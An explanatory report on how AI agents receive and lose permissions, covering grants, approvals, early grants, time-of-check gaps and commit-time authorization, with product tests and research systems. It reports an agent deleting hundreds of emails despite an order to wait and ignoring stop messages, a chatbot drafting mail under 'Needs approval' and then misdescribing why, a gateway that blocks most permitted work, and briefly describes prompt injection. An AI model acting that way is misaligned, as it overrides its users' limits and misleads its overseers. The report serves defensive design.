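# When and on what conditions AI agents are given permission to use tools, data and autonomy

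## How an AI agent comes to have permission

An AI agent is a language model, connected to tools, that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. Its tools may let it read files, search a mailbox, send messages, spend money or change settings. Because the files and money belong to someone, a person has to decide what the agent may do. Computer security has handled such decisions for decades with passwords, user roles and prompts, such as a phone app's request to use the camera. These methods were mostly designed for people, or for programs whose steps a programmer had fixed in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so the person who gives permission often cannot know which actions that permission will cover.

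### One request, step by step

An office worker might ask an AI assistant to draft a report from approved records and, once her manager has approved the report, email it to one named contact at a partner firm. Zhou and Zhang (2026) work through almost the same case in their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and traces one request through the loop. The same steps apply to the worker's report. Her message goes to the harness, the program that surrounds the model and runs its tools. The harness combines her request, the earlier conversation, stored preferences and a description of each tool into one text and passes it to the model. The model can only return more text,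 so when it needs the records it returns a tool call, a structured line that names a tool and its arguments, such as a search tool with the folder and quarter to search. The harness reads the line, runs the search, appends the result and calls the model again. After several rounds the model has a draft, and later it returns a call to the email tool with Alice's address and the report attached. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or after a maximum number of steps.

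The harness sends the mail service a request and a credential, which is a token, key or login that the service accepts as proof of what the holder may do. The service never receives the worker's sentence, and it sends the mail if the credential is valid.

This makes the harness the natural place to stop a bad tool call. Pirch and colleagues compare it to an operating system's kernel, which stands between programs and the machine's resources, and they treat the model as the untrusted user. An instruction in the prompt, such as "email nobody but Alice", only influences the model's output, and later text in the same context can override it. A check in the harness applies whatever the model outputs, but it is reliable only if the harness itself is sound. In all four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as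 the code that processed incoming text.

### Available, permitted, granted, approved

Zhou and Zhang distinguish between availability, permissions, grants and approvals, which people often conflate in everyday talk about agents. A tool is *available* when the software lets the agent call it. A *permission* is a policy entry that allows a specific operation or access. A *grant* delegates part of the user's authority to the agent under stated conditions and within any limits the organisation sets. An *approval* is an explicit yes from the user or a designated reviewer to a sensitive operation or a wider grant.

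In the report example, the email tool is available as soon as the harness lists it, and it could deliver to any address. "May send mail to Alice" is a permission. The grant is the worker's request that the agent read the approved records, write the report, and send it to Alice once the manager has approved it. The approval is the manager's yes to the finished text. Software companies make similar distinctions. For example, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes separate controls for who may use an app, what the app can do, and when ChatGPT asks first.

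Permission for one action does not cover the next. The agent needs access to the records to read them. It needs separate permission to send them to an outside analysis service, because that discloses them, and another to show the draft to a second agent for review. Delivery to Alice must meet the grant's terms on content, recipient and approval.

Zhou and Zhang add a distinction between evidence and authority. If a trusted directory gives Alice's address, the address is evidence that helps the agent carry out the grant it has. If a retrieved record contains a line saying to send a copy to Bob, following it would require a larger grant, which a record has no authority to give. The model receives both the address and the instruction as text in its context. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read.

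### Five moments, and who decides

An agent can receive permission well before a task, during it, or immediately before it acts. The decision can come from a person, a rule written in advance, or an automated reviewer, which is a model that decides in a person's place whether an action may proceed.

| Moment | In the report example | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting an account | The worker links her mailbox and the records store | The user; an administrator, for everybody or as a limit on everybody |
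| Starting a task | She attaches the records folder and agrees to a plan | The user, within an administrator's limits |
| First use | The agent reaches for the mailbox for the first time | The user, whose answer may stand for later tasks |
| Each action | Every search, edit and message | The user, a rule or an automated reviewer |
| Commit point | The email leaves | The user or a named approver, here the manager; a rule or an automated reviewer |

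An assistant usually connects to an account through OAuth, a standard that lets outside software act in a user's account without receiving the password. The worker clicks "Connect" in the assistant, and her browser opens the mail provider's sign-in page. After she signs in, the provider shows a consent screen listing the scopes that the assistant requests. A scope is a set of operations and resources, such as reading mail or sending it. When she agrees, the provider issues a token to the company that runs the assistant. From then on the harness can attach that token to its calls, and the provider checks that the token is genuine and covers the operation. The worker may connect her account weeks before anyone thinks of a report.

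The consent screen lists permissions by the provider's categories. It may have a line for sending mail, but not one for sending a single report to Alice after a manager approves it. The user also can't always accept some permissions and refuse others. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, someone who connects Google apps can select fewer apps but must approve every permission requested for the ones she selects.

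Zhou and Zhang show how a grant can shrink to less than its meaning on the way into a credential. The worker's policy correctly names the content and the recipient. The system then turns it into a general permission to send mail, and the mail service, which receives only that, validates the token correctly and lets a message to Bob through. They state the requirement that this breaks as

$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

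Here *P* is the approved policy, *M(P)* the credentials and checks that implement it, and 𝓔 the effects that those controls allow. The function α restates these effects in the policy's terms so that the two can be compared. Every effect the controls allow must be one the policy permits. In the example, the controls allow a message to Bob that the policy does not permit. The harness can apply the missing limits before the request goes out, the service can check them, or a narrower credential can include them.

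In a company, an administrator usually acts before the worker does. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires an owner of the organisation's account to enable a connector (a link to an outside service) before each member signs in separately. With the optional auto-connect setting, the owner authorises the connector once and members inherit access at their first login, so a worker may have an agent connected to her records without ever having agreed to a list of scopes. The owner can also restrict a connector, for instance by letting Claude search and summarise email but not send it, and members cannot override the restriction. These settings never widen access. Claude can reach only what the person's own account can reach, unless a custom connector uses a shared credential, in which case it can reach whatever that credential covers.

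Users can grant permission at the start of a task, when they know what the task is. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* describes a version of its desktop software in which users choose the folders that the agent may work in for that session. It can open, change and add files at any level of a chosen folder, though administrators can limit the choice. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, has a mode in which it researches the job and writes a plan, and in most sessions it cannot edit the code until the user approves the plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, the approval prompt also lets the user choose whether to review later edits one by one or leave them to automated review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they do read the plans.

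An agent can ask for permission at first use, when the need has become concrete. When Claude is working in a shared channel and a task first requires a person's connector, Anthropic has it show a prompt that only that person can see. In auto mode, Claude Code similarly asks the first time its file tools reach outside the working folders. Two of the four possible answers apply only to that read, one allows all such reads from then on, and one blocks them in every later session. A question about a single file can therefore lead to a permission that lasts until someone withdraws it.

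Before each action, the person may see a card asking for approval. ChatGPT's card names the app and the proposed action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the possible answers, which include declining, allowing the action once and, on some personal accounts, always allowing it. People pay less attention as prompts pile up, a problem called approval fatigue, so products let rules or software make many of these decisions. Claude Code's auto mode first applies rules written by the user or an administrator, with some exceptions. The harness then allows most read-only actions and edits in the working folder. Finally, a classifier, a second model that acts as an automated reviewer, decides on nearly everything that remains.

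The commit point is the last moment when anyone can still stop an action before it takes lasting effect. For the report, this is the send call, since a draft can sit in a mailbox without harm. After that, as Zhou and Zhang point out, withdrawing the agent's credential neither cancels a request the service has already received nor recalls a delivered message. Some products require approval at particular commit points regardless of other settings. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, asks in every mode before it permanently deletes files, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*.

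### Five commercial agents in mid-2026

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested what this looks like to a user. Between late May and early June 2026, they tried Claude's chatbot, Claude Cowork and three OpenAI products: ChatGPT's ordinary chat, its agent mode (which controls a remote browser) and Codex (a desktop agent). They set up each product in a clean environment and, where it let users grant permissions, granted a few, such as access to a Gmail account made for the experiment. They then asked for tasks that needed those permissions, repeated the tasks under every setting, and tried again after withdrawing the access. All five products are closed, so the results describe only behaviour visible from outside.

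ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that came under a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to turn the prompts off or agree in advance. Agent mode offered no permission settings for the remote browser, and the agent did things there without asking, such as opening Gmail, that needed permission in chat mode. Codex asked for approval by default. It had a visible switch for automated review, initially off, which applied to every tool in the session or to none.

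Once a user had allowed Claude Cowork to read or delete files in a folder, no control in the app revoked that access. New sessions started without it, but an old session reopened from the history still had it. Apart from changing operating-system settings, uninstalling the app was the only permanent remedy found.

The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude nevertheless created an email draft without asking, and the call was tagged `approvalRequired: false` in the browser's log. When asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from the prompt. A model's account of its own behaviour is weaker evidence than the log entry. Michael and Roesner reproduced the result on at least three occasions across June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The consequences were minor, since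 this was only a draft and nobody outside the account saw it. But a user who chose "Needs approval" had good reason to expect that a person would decide, and no setting guaranteed that short of blocking the tool.

### What has changed since

Several of these findings no longer describe the products. By the start of September, ChatGPT users could give permission in advance. OpenAI lists settings from "Always ask", under which ChatGPT asks even before reading, through "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions" to "Allow all actions". The standard account-wide menu leaves out "Allow all actions", but an individual app or connected account may offer it. These settings govern only when ChatGPT asks. Changing one does not revoke access that the provider has already given, so a user has to disconnect the account to end that access.

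Anthropic kept the behaviour that Michael and Roesner had objected to, and documented it. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, in a copy from late November, describes three modes. In Manual mode, a tool marked "Needs approval" runs only after the user approves it. In Auto mode, it runs without approval unless an automated check flags the action as risky, and in Skip mode it always runs without approval. Auto is becoming the default on most paid plans, while Enterprise accounts start in Manual.

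Anthropic is gradually rolling out a fourth setting, "Always ask", which comes close to what the old label seemed to mean. Anthropic has built Claude to ask before each use of a tool with this setting, in all three modes. The setting covers only the chosen tool, however, and Claude may be able to get the same information through another one. If the user later picks "Always allow" for that tool, even from her phone, that choice replaces "Always ask". Anthropic's example of a tool worth the setting is one that sends email, an ability that Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reported as new in August. For the worker with the report, "Needs approval" on the email tool may mean that Claude asks nobody before sending. Even under "Always ask", Claude asks her as the user, and it is up to her to make sure that the manager has approved.

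Users can withdraw the permissions a Cowork session held by deleting the session, an option added in the second half of June, according to Anthropic's release notes. *Use Claude Cowork safely* advises care over which folders to connect but includes no steps for disconnecting one.

### Twenty-one proposals

Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 research systems from 2024 to 2026 that let users, not just the product's maker, determine an agent's permissions. They sorted the systems by three aims. Twelve are designed to reduce the user's effort, typically by letting users write rules in plain language or by having a model predict the rules from their requests. Eleven express rules formally, in a notation with an exact meaning, such as labels that mark data as private or public. Twelve enforce rules deterministically, which means that ordinary code or the user, rather than an AI model, decides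 whether a tool call breaks them. Michael and Roesner conclude that none of the 21 fully achieves all three aims.

That "none" is slightly overstated, because their own lists include FORGE, a system by Palumbo and colleagues, under every heading. FORGE's users write policies in natural language, an AI model translates them into formal rules, and code enforces the rules. The translation may disqualify it, because the code will enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. So the combination seems to have been at least partly achieved, but by moving the problem from checking the agent's calls to checking the translation.

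The research systems do worse than the products at letting users change permissions. Only six of the 21 clearly let a user alter or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those six allow this only between sessions. Another two update their policies from the user's answers to prompts but give the user no way to undo what they have inferred.

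## Permissions granted before their conditions are met

An early grant is a permission given before the conditions for using it are met. For example, the worker may ask the assistant on Monday to email her report once her manager has approved it, but the manager may not read the draft until Wednesday. A condition is any fact that must be true for the action to be right, such as a manager's approval, a passed test, a price below a limit or a date that has arrived.

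Whether an agent can use a permission before its condition is met depends on what checks the condition. Sometimes the service does. If a ticket seller opens its sale at noon on Friday, an agent that tries to buy on Thursday gets an error, whatever permissions it holds. Granting permission early can be harmless in such cases, because the agent can't use it until the sale opens.

The harness can also check for the manager's approval and hold back the email until it has a record of it. But the mail token would already work, so this protection fails if the harness has a flaw or the agent finds another way to reach the mail service.

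Often nothing checks the condition, which exists only as a sentence in the model's context. In that case the email tool and the token both work on Monday, so the worker has in effect granted permission to send at once. The words "once my manager has approved it" make the model less likely to call the tool early, but if it does, the email is sent.

A service can enforce a condition only if it has the information needed to check it. A mail service receives the recipient's address and the time of the request, but it has no record of a manager's approval unless somebody builds a way to supply one. This may be why so many conditions are written only in the prompt.

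| Order to the agent | Only stated to the model | Checked by the harness | Enforced by the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit code only if the tests pass | A line in the project's instruction file | The harness blocks the commit until it has recorded a passing test run | The code-hosting service refuses the change until the tests pass there |
| Delete no email until told to | A line in the chat | The harness holds every delete call until the user says yes | The mail service rejects deletions because the credential does not cover them |
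| Buy two tickets for at most 1,000 dollars | A line in the chat | The harness compares the total with the limit before it pays | The card provider releases no payment above the limit |

### "Commit only if the tests pass"

People who use coding agents often write conditions like this. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FAVA*, collected public code repositories containing a CLAUDE.md or AGENT.md file, which coding agents read as standing instructions. They kept AI-agent projects created or maintained in 2026 and removed inactive projects, stubs and projects with faked popularity ratings. In 90% of the repositories they found rules about order, such as not committing code (recording changes in the project's history) before running the tests. Over 40% contained nested or conditional rules, such as allowing internet access only for queries to an official interface.

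Zhang and colleagues do not state in their text how many repositories they analysed, so the precision of these percentages is hard to judge. The sample also covers people who build AI agents, who may write more elaborate instructions than other programmers. Zhang and colleagues describe the projects as "enforcing" the rules, but an instruction file only states conditions to a model, and enforcing them requires a separate check.

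A check is hard to enforce because an agent that can run tests can usually run other commands too, including the one that commits. Git, the standard tool for recording code changes, can run a test before each commit, but a command-line option skips it.

FAVA, Zhang and colleagues' system, puts the check in a gateway between the agent and its tools. A language model reads the task and the project's rules and records in a structured form what the agent may do, what it must do beforehand and where data may go. Ordinary code turns this record into a graph of files, tool calls and destinations, with edges showing which depends on which. Just before any action that changes something, a solver (a program that tests whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once) checks whether the action can be allowed without breaking a rule, and the gateway allows or blocks it. As the agent works, FAVA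 adds each new event to the graph and runs the solver again.

Zhang and colleagues encode the rule about tests as

$$A[v,\mathrm{commit}] \Rightarrow \mathrm{Seen}(t_p, v)$$

Here *v* is a step in the agent's run. *A[v, commit]* is true when that step has permission to commit, and *Seen(t_p, v)* is true only when an earlier step produced an observation that the tests passed. The arrow means "only if", so without such an observation the agent has no permission to commit. The developer can therefore write the rule weeks ahead without letting the agent commit before the tests pass. FAVA builds its record of the run from the tool calls themselves, so a remark by the model that the tests passed should not count. The rule as written has one gap, because it does not block a commit if the agent edits the code after the tests have passed.

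Most of the facts that FAVA adds to its graph can only remove permissions. For example, once the agent has read a secret, a rule against sending secrets over the network applies to everything derived from that secret. Zhang and colleagues show that adding such facts never allows an action that was blocked. A passing test does allow a blocked action, so they exclude it from this guarantee and treat it as fulfilling an explicit rule. A false "tests passed" is therefore dangerous, because it allows an action that the rule was meant to block.

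Zhang and colleagues then ran FAVA on 801 cases from three sets of agent tests. Its decision to allow or block was correct in 90.5% of cases, and it stopped 631 of the 638 actions it should have stopped. But it also stopped most of the permitted work on two of the test sets. It allowed 1 of 16 permitted cases on OctoBench, which tests whether coding agents follow a repository's instructions, and 2 of 56 on OpenAgentSafety, a set of broader office and software tasks.

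FAVA scored 90.8% on OctoBench and 84.4% on OpenAgentSafety. A gateway that blocked every action would have scored 92.6% and 84.4%. FAVA's advantage over blocking everything comes from the other 225 cases, where it made no mistakes. In 190 of those, the test set supplied the evidence of what had happened, and two competing systems also scored 100%. Zhang and colleagues call these 190 cases a labelled diagnostic.

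The results support the encoding better than they support the whole system. The solver applied the rules correctly when the graph contained the right facts. But when a language model had to extract the facts from ordinary prose, the gateway blocked nearly everything, because Zhang and colleagues designed it to block any case that looked sensitive or ambiguous and never to ask a person. Extraction also caused the opposite error in one repository, where the model missed the project's requirements about tests and exports, so they never reached the graph and the solver allowed the action. Speed was less of a problem, as setup took 18.9 seconds on average and the median check took less than a millisecond.

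### An inbox and an instruction to wait

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her posts about the incident. She had asked the agent to look through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted hundreds of messages anyway. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she orders it by instant message to stop. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and killed its processes.

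Yue had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens a conversation that no longer fits into the model's context. She believes that her instruction was lost in the process, but she was not certain that this fully explained what happened. She had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files, and thought she might have missed one.

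Accounts of the damage vary too. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, which is more than Windows Central reports.

The delete tool worked from the moment Yue connected the account, whatever made the model call it. Her condition existed only in the conversation, so nothing in that account or the test inbox would have stopped a deletion. The weeks of success therefore showed only that the model tended to follow her instruction when the conversation was short.

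A mail credential without the right to delete, or a harness that held every delete call until Yue pressed a button, would have prevented the loss. Compaction could not have removed either safeguard, because neither is part of the conversation. Yan (2026) similarly argues in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a person may step in too late once an agent is running.

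Afterwards the agent told Yue that it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory requiring it to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. The rule is more text for the model to read. It may well survive the next compaction, but it does not restrict the agent's permission to delete.

### An order to buy tickets when the sale opens

Some early grants are hard to avoid. Suppose someone wants two concert tickets and will pay at most 1,000 dollars, but the sale opens at noon on Friday, when she will be on a plane. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses nearly this order as an example of a purchase an agent makes while the buyer is away. It describes AP2, an open protocol for purchases by AI agents that Google announced in September 2025. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, are to continue the work.

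AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider (the company that supplies the user's payment details) and sometimes to the card network. Either kind can be open, setting limits before the final purchase is known, or closed, authorising a particular cart.

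Before the buyer leaves, the agent drafts the two open mandates, which are displayed on a "trusted surface", such as a screen in her wallet app. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires this surface to run on ordinary code without a language model, which makes it harder for a manipulated agent to show the buyer one limit and have her sign another. Once she confirms, for example with a fingerprint, the surface signs the mandates. Each open mandate includes the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate cannot use it without the matching private key.

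When the sale opens, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs its contents. The agent then signs closed mandates that include a hash of the signed cart, a short code that changes if anything in the cart changes. It presents the open and closed mandates together. The credential provider checks the payment against the limits the buyer signed and releases a payment token only if the payment meets all of them. The merchant checks the goods in the same way. AP2 requires both checks to run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses a language model to handle orders.

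The protocol has standard fields for most of what the buyer wants: a maximum amount, the earliest and latest payment dates, permitted sellers, and acceptable items with quantities. It also recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandates last an hour, but the buyer's would have to last until her deadline.

"Close to the stage" is harder to express because AP2 has no field for it. The agent would have to turn the wish into a list of acceptable item numbers, which the seller may not publish before the sale opens. If a merchant is unsure whether it can meet an order, AP2 lets it bring the buyer back to confirm. A limit that the checking party does not recognise counts as failed, so the purchase stops instead of going ahead without the condition, but a buyer who is on a plane and can't respond then gets no tickets. If nobody recorded the wish as a limit,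 two seats behind a pillar for 990 dollars would pass every check.

AP2 also requires the agent to buy only once, but it enforces this less firmly than the price limit. The agent must not use the same open mandate for a second purchase unless it has received a rejection of the first. Card networks and credential providers may reject an overlapping purchase but are not required to. The specification suggests that ordinary code in the agent's harness check each closed mandate before signing it. The rule therefore depends mainly on the harness, although the protocol otherwise treats every language model as a potential attacker. If an agent were manipulated and its harness failed, it might buy two pairs of tickets, each within the price limit.

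In a simpler version of the scheme, the company that provides the agent signs for the user. Merchants then have to trust that the company asked her and that its agent cannot access the signing key.

### How a condition drops out of a credential

AP2 carries the buyer's limits through to the companies that take the payment. A typical mail token carries much less. In Zhou and Zhang's example, the general permission to send mail doesn't specify when the mail may be sent, what it may say or who may receive it. If the worker's policy requires the manager's approval, the token omits that condition too, so it works before the manager has read anything.

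Their containment formula, under which the controls may allow only what the policy permits, covers the timing as well. For rules about order, both sides of the formula describe whole histories instead of single actions. With *S* for the summary and ⟦*P*⟧ for the histories that the policy permits, the worker's policy gives

$$\langle \mathrm{approve}(S),\ \mathrm{send}(S,\mathrm{Alice})\rangle \in [\![P]\!] \qquad \langle \mathrm{send}(S,\mathrm{Alice})\rangle \notin [\![P]\!]$$

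Both histories have the same content and recipient, and the second lacks only the manager's approval. The mail token allows both, so it violates the formula's requirement even if the agent never writes to Bob.

A system that blocks every action satisfies the formula, since the empty set is a subset of any set, but it does no useful work. FAVA's results on OctoBench come close to this. Zhou and Zhang accept that an implementation may preserve a policy's restrictions while reducing useful work, so anyone who tests such a system also needs to measure how much permitted work it allows.

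The formula also takes the written policy *P* as given. Zhou and Zhang treat capturing what the user permits and preserving it during execution as separate obligations. If the policy's writer forgets to require the manager's approval, a system can enforce the policy perfectly and still send an unapproved report. FAVA's missed test requirement was this kind of error, because the rule had been lost before the solver started.

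Software can sometimes verify containment in advance. According to Zhou and Zhang, this requires a policy language simple enough for a computer to decide every question in it, an estimate of each tool's effects that errs on the side of including too much, and no unmonitored way around the checks. They propose "effect contracts", which list what data each tool can read, where it can send that data and what it can change. Somebody has to keep the contracts up to date, because a tool can start forwarding data to an outside company without changing its name or arguments, and a permission given for the old version may not cover what it now does.

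AP2's documentation is inconsistent about the units of a payment limit. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but its example gives the maximum as 100.50. A developer who follows the definition would write a limit of $1,000 as 100000. A payment company that built its check from the example could read this as $100,000, and the buyer's signature would be valid either way.

### The argument against early grants

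The case for withholding a permission until its condition holds rests on three premises.

One is that agents sometimes use the authority they have. If the worker's mail token works on Monday and the manager approves the report on Wednesday, every step that the agent takes in between is an opportunity to send too early. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of *n* steps carries the same small, independent chance *p* of a premature send. The chance of at least one is then

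$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand steps is about 63%. This is not a forecast, because real failures are not independent, and one compaction can remove an instruction from every later step. But it shows that a long wait can make failure likely even when each step is fairly safe.

Another premise is that agents do not reliably hold back when they have only been told to. Yue's inbox is a clear example, but it is one case, and nobody knows how many similar instructions agents have obeyed. Zhang and colleagues compared FAVA with GuardAgent, which they describe as a safety policy that exists only in a prompt. GuardAgent let through 402 of the 638 actions it should have blocked, ranging from none of 20 on one test set to 191 of 201 on another. But Zhou and Zhang describe GuardAgent as a system that generates checking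 code, so the version tested may have been weaker than the original. It was also judging proposed actions, which differs from an agent restraining itself. The evidence shows that stated conditions can fail, but it gives no usable failure rate for a current agent told to wait. When an action cannot be undone, such as sending an email, the possibility of failure may be reason enough to build a check.

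The last premise is that the person who grants permission knows least at the start. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent often receives its authority before its plan is complete, because it may discover what it needs only from intermediate results. On Monday the worker has not seen the report, and she cannot know that the records will turn out to contain a client's name or that Alice will have moved to another firm by Wednesday. Someone deciding on Wednesday could take both into account.

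Enforcement addresses only part of this argument. If the mail service or a sound harness blocks every email before the approval, the agent has no authority to misuse, so its self-restraint no longer matters. But the worker is still ignorant on Monday, and an enforced condition holds her to the limits she thought of, as the example of the seats behind the pillar shows. Yan likewise notes that rules written in advance may not fit later cases.

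The strongest argument for granting permission early is that the person will sometimes be away when the condition is met. If a concert sells out in ten minutes, an agent that has to wait for the buyer's plane to land will buy nothing. If she can't grant permission early through a signed mandate, she might give the agent her card number and a sentence about the price, which is a much worse early grant. She knows less on Thursday than she would on Friday, but she already knows her budget and her dates, which are the limits that AP2 can enforce.

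Zhou and Zhang suggest two ways to soften the choice. A person can authorise some adaptation in advance, for example by letting an agent follow instructions from a manager's task list as long as those instructions stay within a fixed set of actions. Or she can grant authority in stages, first to explore and then, once the agent has learned what the task requires, to act. Staging means she doesn't have to authorise the action before she knows what it involves, but somebody has to be available to answer the second request. The concert-goer could partly use staging by having the agent fetch the seating plan before she boards, then signing a mandate that lists the blocks she would accept.

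The report is an easier case because the manager has to read the draft anyway. The agent can prepare it now and get permission to send it when she approves it. If the worker expects to be away on Wednesday, she can set the harness to release the email once the manager's approval is recorded. Leaving the condition in the prompt instead would save the worker a few minutes of setup, but the agent might send the report before the manager has read it.

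## Approvals that no longer cover the action

Suppose the manager reads the report on Wednesday and approves it. The harness records her approval, so the condition the worker set on Monday is now met. The agent could still send an email without her approval in two ways.

Her approval may never have covered the email, even if nothing changes between her answer and the send call. If the approval card showed her the report and Alice's address but left out a second attachment with the raw records, the agent sends more than she agreed to.

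A user may also withdraw an approval before the agent acts on it. For example, at 10:00 an agent reads a user's approval to email a report. At 11:00 she notices a client's name in the text and withdraws her approval, but the agent relies on what it read earlier and sends the report at 11:05.

A fuller approval card, together with a check that the outgoing email matches it, would catch the extra attachment but not the withdrawal, because in that case the email is exactly the one she approved. To catch the withdrawal, the harness has to look up the approval again when it sends the email.

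### The gap between checking and using

Programmers call the second failure a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the outdated result. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe the classic case in operating systems. A privileged program checks whether it may open the file with a certain name, then uses that name to open it. Between the two steps, an attacker makes the name point to another file, so the program opens a file it never checked. One defence is to check and open the file in a single operation. Another is to keep a direct reference to the file instead of relying on its name.

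Agents have a wider gap because the model takes seconds to choose its next step. Jiang and colleagues studied agents that operate websites. Such an agent might read a price below the user's limit and decide to buy. While the model is working, the page refreshes and the price rises, but the confirm button stays where it was and the agent presses it. They define the problem as

$$s_c \neq s_u \ \land\ \mathrm{Bind}(a,s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a,s_u)$$

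Here *s_c* is the page's state when the agent checks it, *s_u* is its state when the agent acts, and *Bind(a, s)* is the button or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The page has changed between the check and the action, and *a* now refers to a different button or value.

They tested ten open-source browser agents and found the problem widespread. Their remedy monitors the page while the model plans and cancels the action if a relevant part has changed. This cuts the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but can't close it, because browsers give outside programs no standard way to freeze a page.

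In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) found a possible gap between check and use in 56 of 66 banking, travel and office tasks for agents that call tools directly. Combining pairs of tool calls into single operations cut the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, lists only this paper and one other on the problem.

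Both papers deal with changes in what the agent acts on. When the manager withdraws her approval, the text, attachment and address stay the same, so a check that only compares them would still pass. The wait may also last hours, which gives the approval far more time to lapse.

### Authorisation during use

The idea that permission should be checked again after access begins is older than AI agents. In 2004 Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, observed that access control usually checks a right before access begins and then lets the access continue without further checks. They proposed a model, usage control, in which the decision can continue during use. For a user *s*, an object *o* and a right *r*, one of its rules is

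$$\mathrm{stopped}(s,o,r) \Leftarrow \neg\,\mathrm{onA}(\mathrm{ATT}(s),\mathrm{ATT}(o),r)$$

*OnA* is a test that the system repeats during the access, and if the test fails, the system stops the access. *ATT* stands for attributes of the user and the object, such as a membership or remaining credit. For example, a service that admits ten users at a time might end the oldest session when an eleventh user arrives. Park and Sandhu also mention repeated checks for revocation, which they say systems rarely implemented.

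This model suits an agent that reads from a records store over several days, because the store can cut the agent off as soon as the worker loses her own access. Sending an email is almost instant, but time passes between approval and sending, so the check has to come at the end of that wait, at the commit point.

### Five kinds of evidence

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) develops this idea as commit-time authorization, which allows an action to take effect only if a complete justification for it holds at that moment. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence.

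| Evidence | What must hold at the commit point | In the report example |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | The approval is still in force and names the whole action | The manager has not withdrawn her approval to send this report to Alice |
| Current premises | The outside facts behind the approval still hold | Alice still works at the partner firm |
| Completed dependencies | Any work that had to come first is finished | The second agent has finished reviewing the draft |
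| Exact binding | The request matches the approved action | The text, attachments and recipient are those the manager saw |
| Eligible path | The route the agent is using is still open | The worker has not cancelled this task |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and the action determines whether the other three are required. The party responsible for each fact signs a claim about it. For instance, the approval system can confirm the manager's approval, and the partner's directory can confirm Alice's job. The agent can pass on the identifiers of these claims but can't create or alter the claims, so the text "the manager has approved" in its context has no effect on the check.

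All the evidence for allowing an action must come from the same justification. Santos-Grueiro shows why with a support ticket. A change is approved when the ticket is at version 7 (approval 3). The ticket then moves to version 8, and the change is approved again (approval 4), but this second approval is later revoked. Approval 3 has not been revoked, but it applies to version 7.

A careless checker might ask whether there is a live approval and find approval 3. It might then ask whether an approval matches the current version and find approval 4. Both answers are true, so the checker would allow the change at version 8, although no live approval was given for that version. The mistake is in the order of the quantifiers:

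$$\exists J\,\forall k\;\mathrm{Holds}(J,k) \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \forall k\,\exists J\;\mathrm{Holds}(J,k)$$

In the formulas, *J* is a justification and *k* is a kind of evidence. Commit-time authorization requires the formula on the left, in which a single justification supplies every kind of evidence. The faulty checker tests the formula on the right, in which each kind can come from a different justification. To prevent this, every signed claim names the justification it belongs to, and the checker rejects claims that name different justifications.

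A stale approval does no harm if another complete one exists. If approval 4 were still valid, the change could go ahead on approval 4 alone. Santos-Grueiro found the mixing error only in cases constructed to test for it, so the error has been shown to be possible but is not known to have happened in practice.

The check must also happen in the same step as the action. A service can lock the relevant records while it checks the evidence and makes the change. If approval is withdrawn in the meantime, the withdrawal has to wait until the service has finished. Santos-Grueiro tested this on three small services with 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised actions. Checking the resource again just before acting stopped only three of the unauthorised actions. A full check inside the service's write operation stopped all 12, and neither method blocked an authorised action.

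A mail provider usually can't access the manager's approval, so in the report example the harness has to do this job. It could lock the approval record while it hands the email to the mail service, and treat that handover as the commit point.

### Failures in released products

Santos-Grueiro checked whether such failures occur in practice by collecting security advisories (notices that describe flaws in released software) for three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Seventeen advisories met the selection rules. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the product did. For example, Cursor showed the user a command but hid its arguments, and Claude Code could install the latest version of a plugin when the user had approved a specific earlier version.

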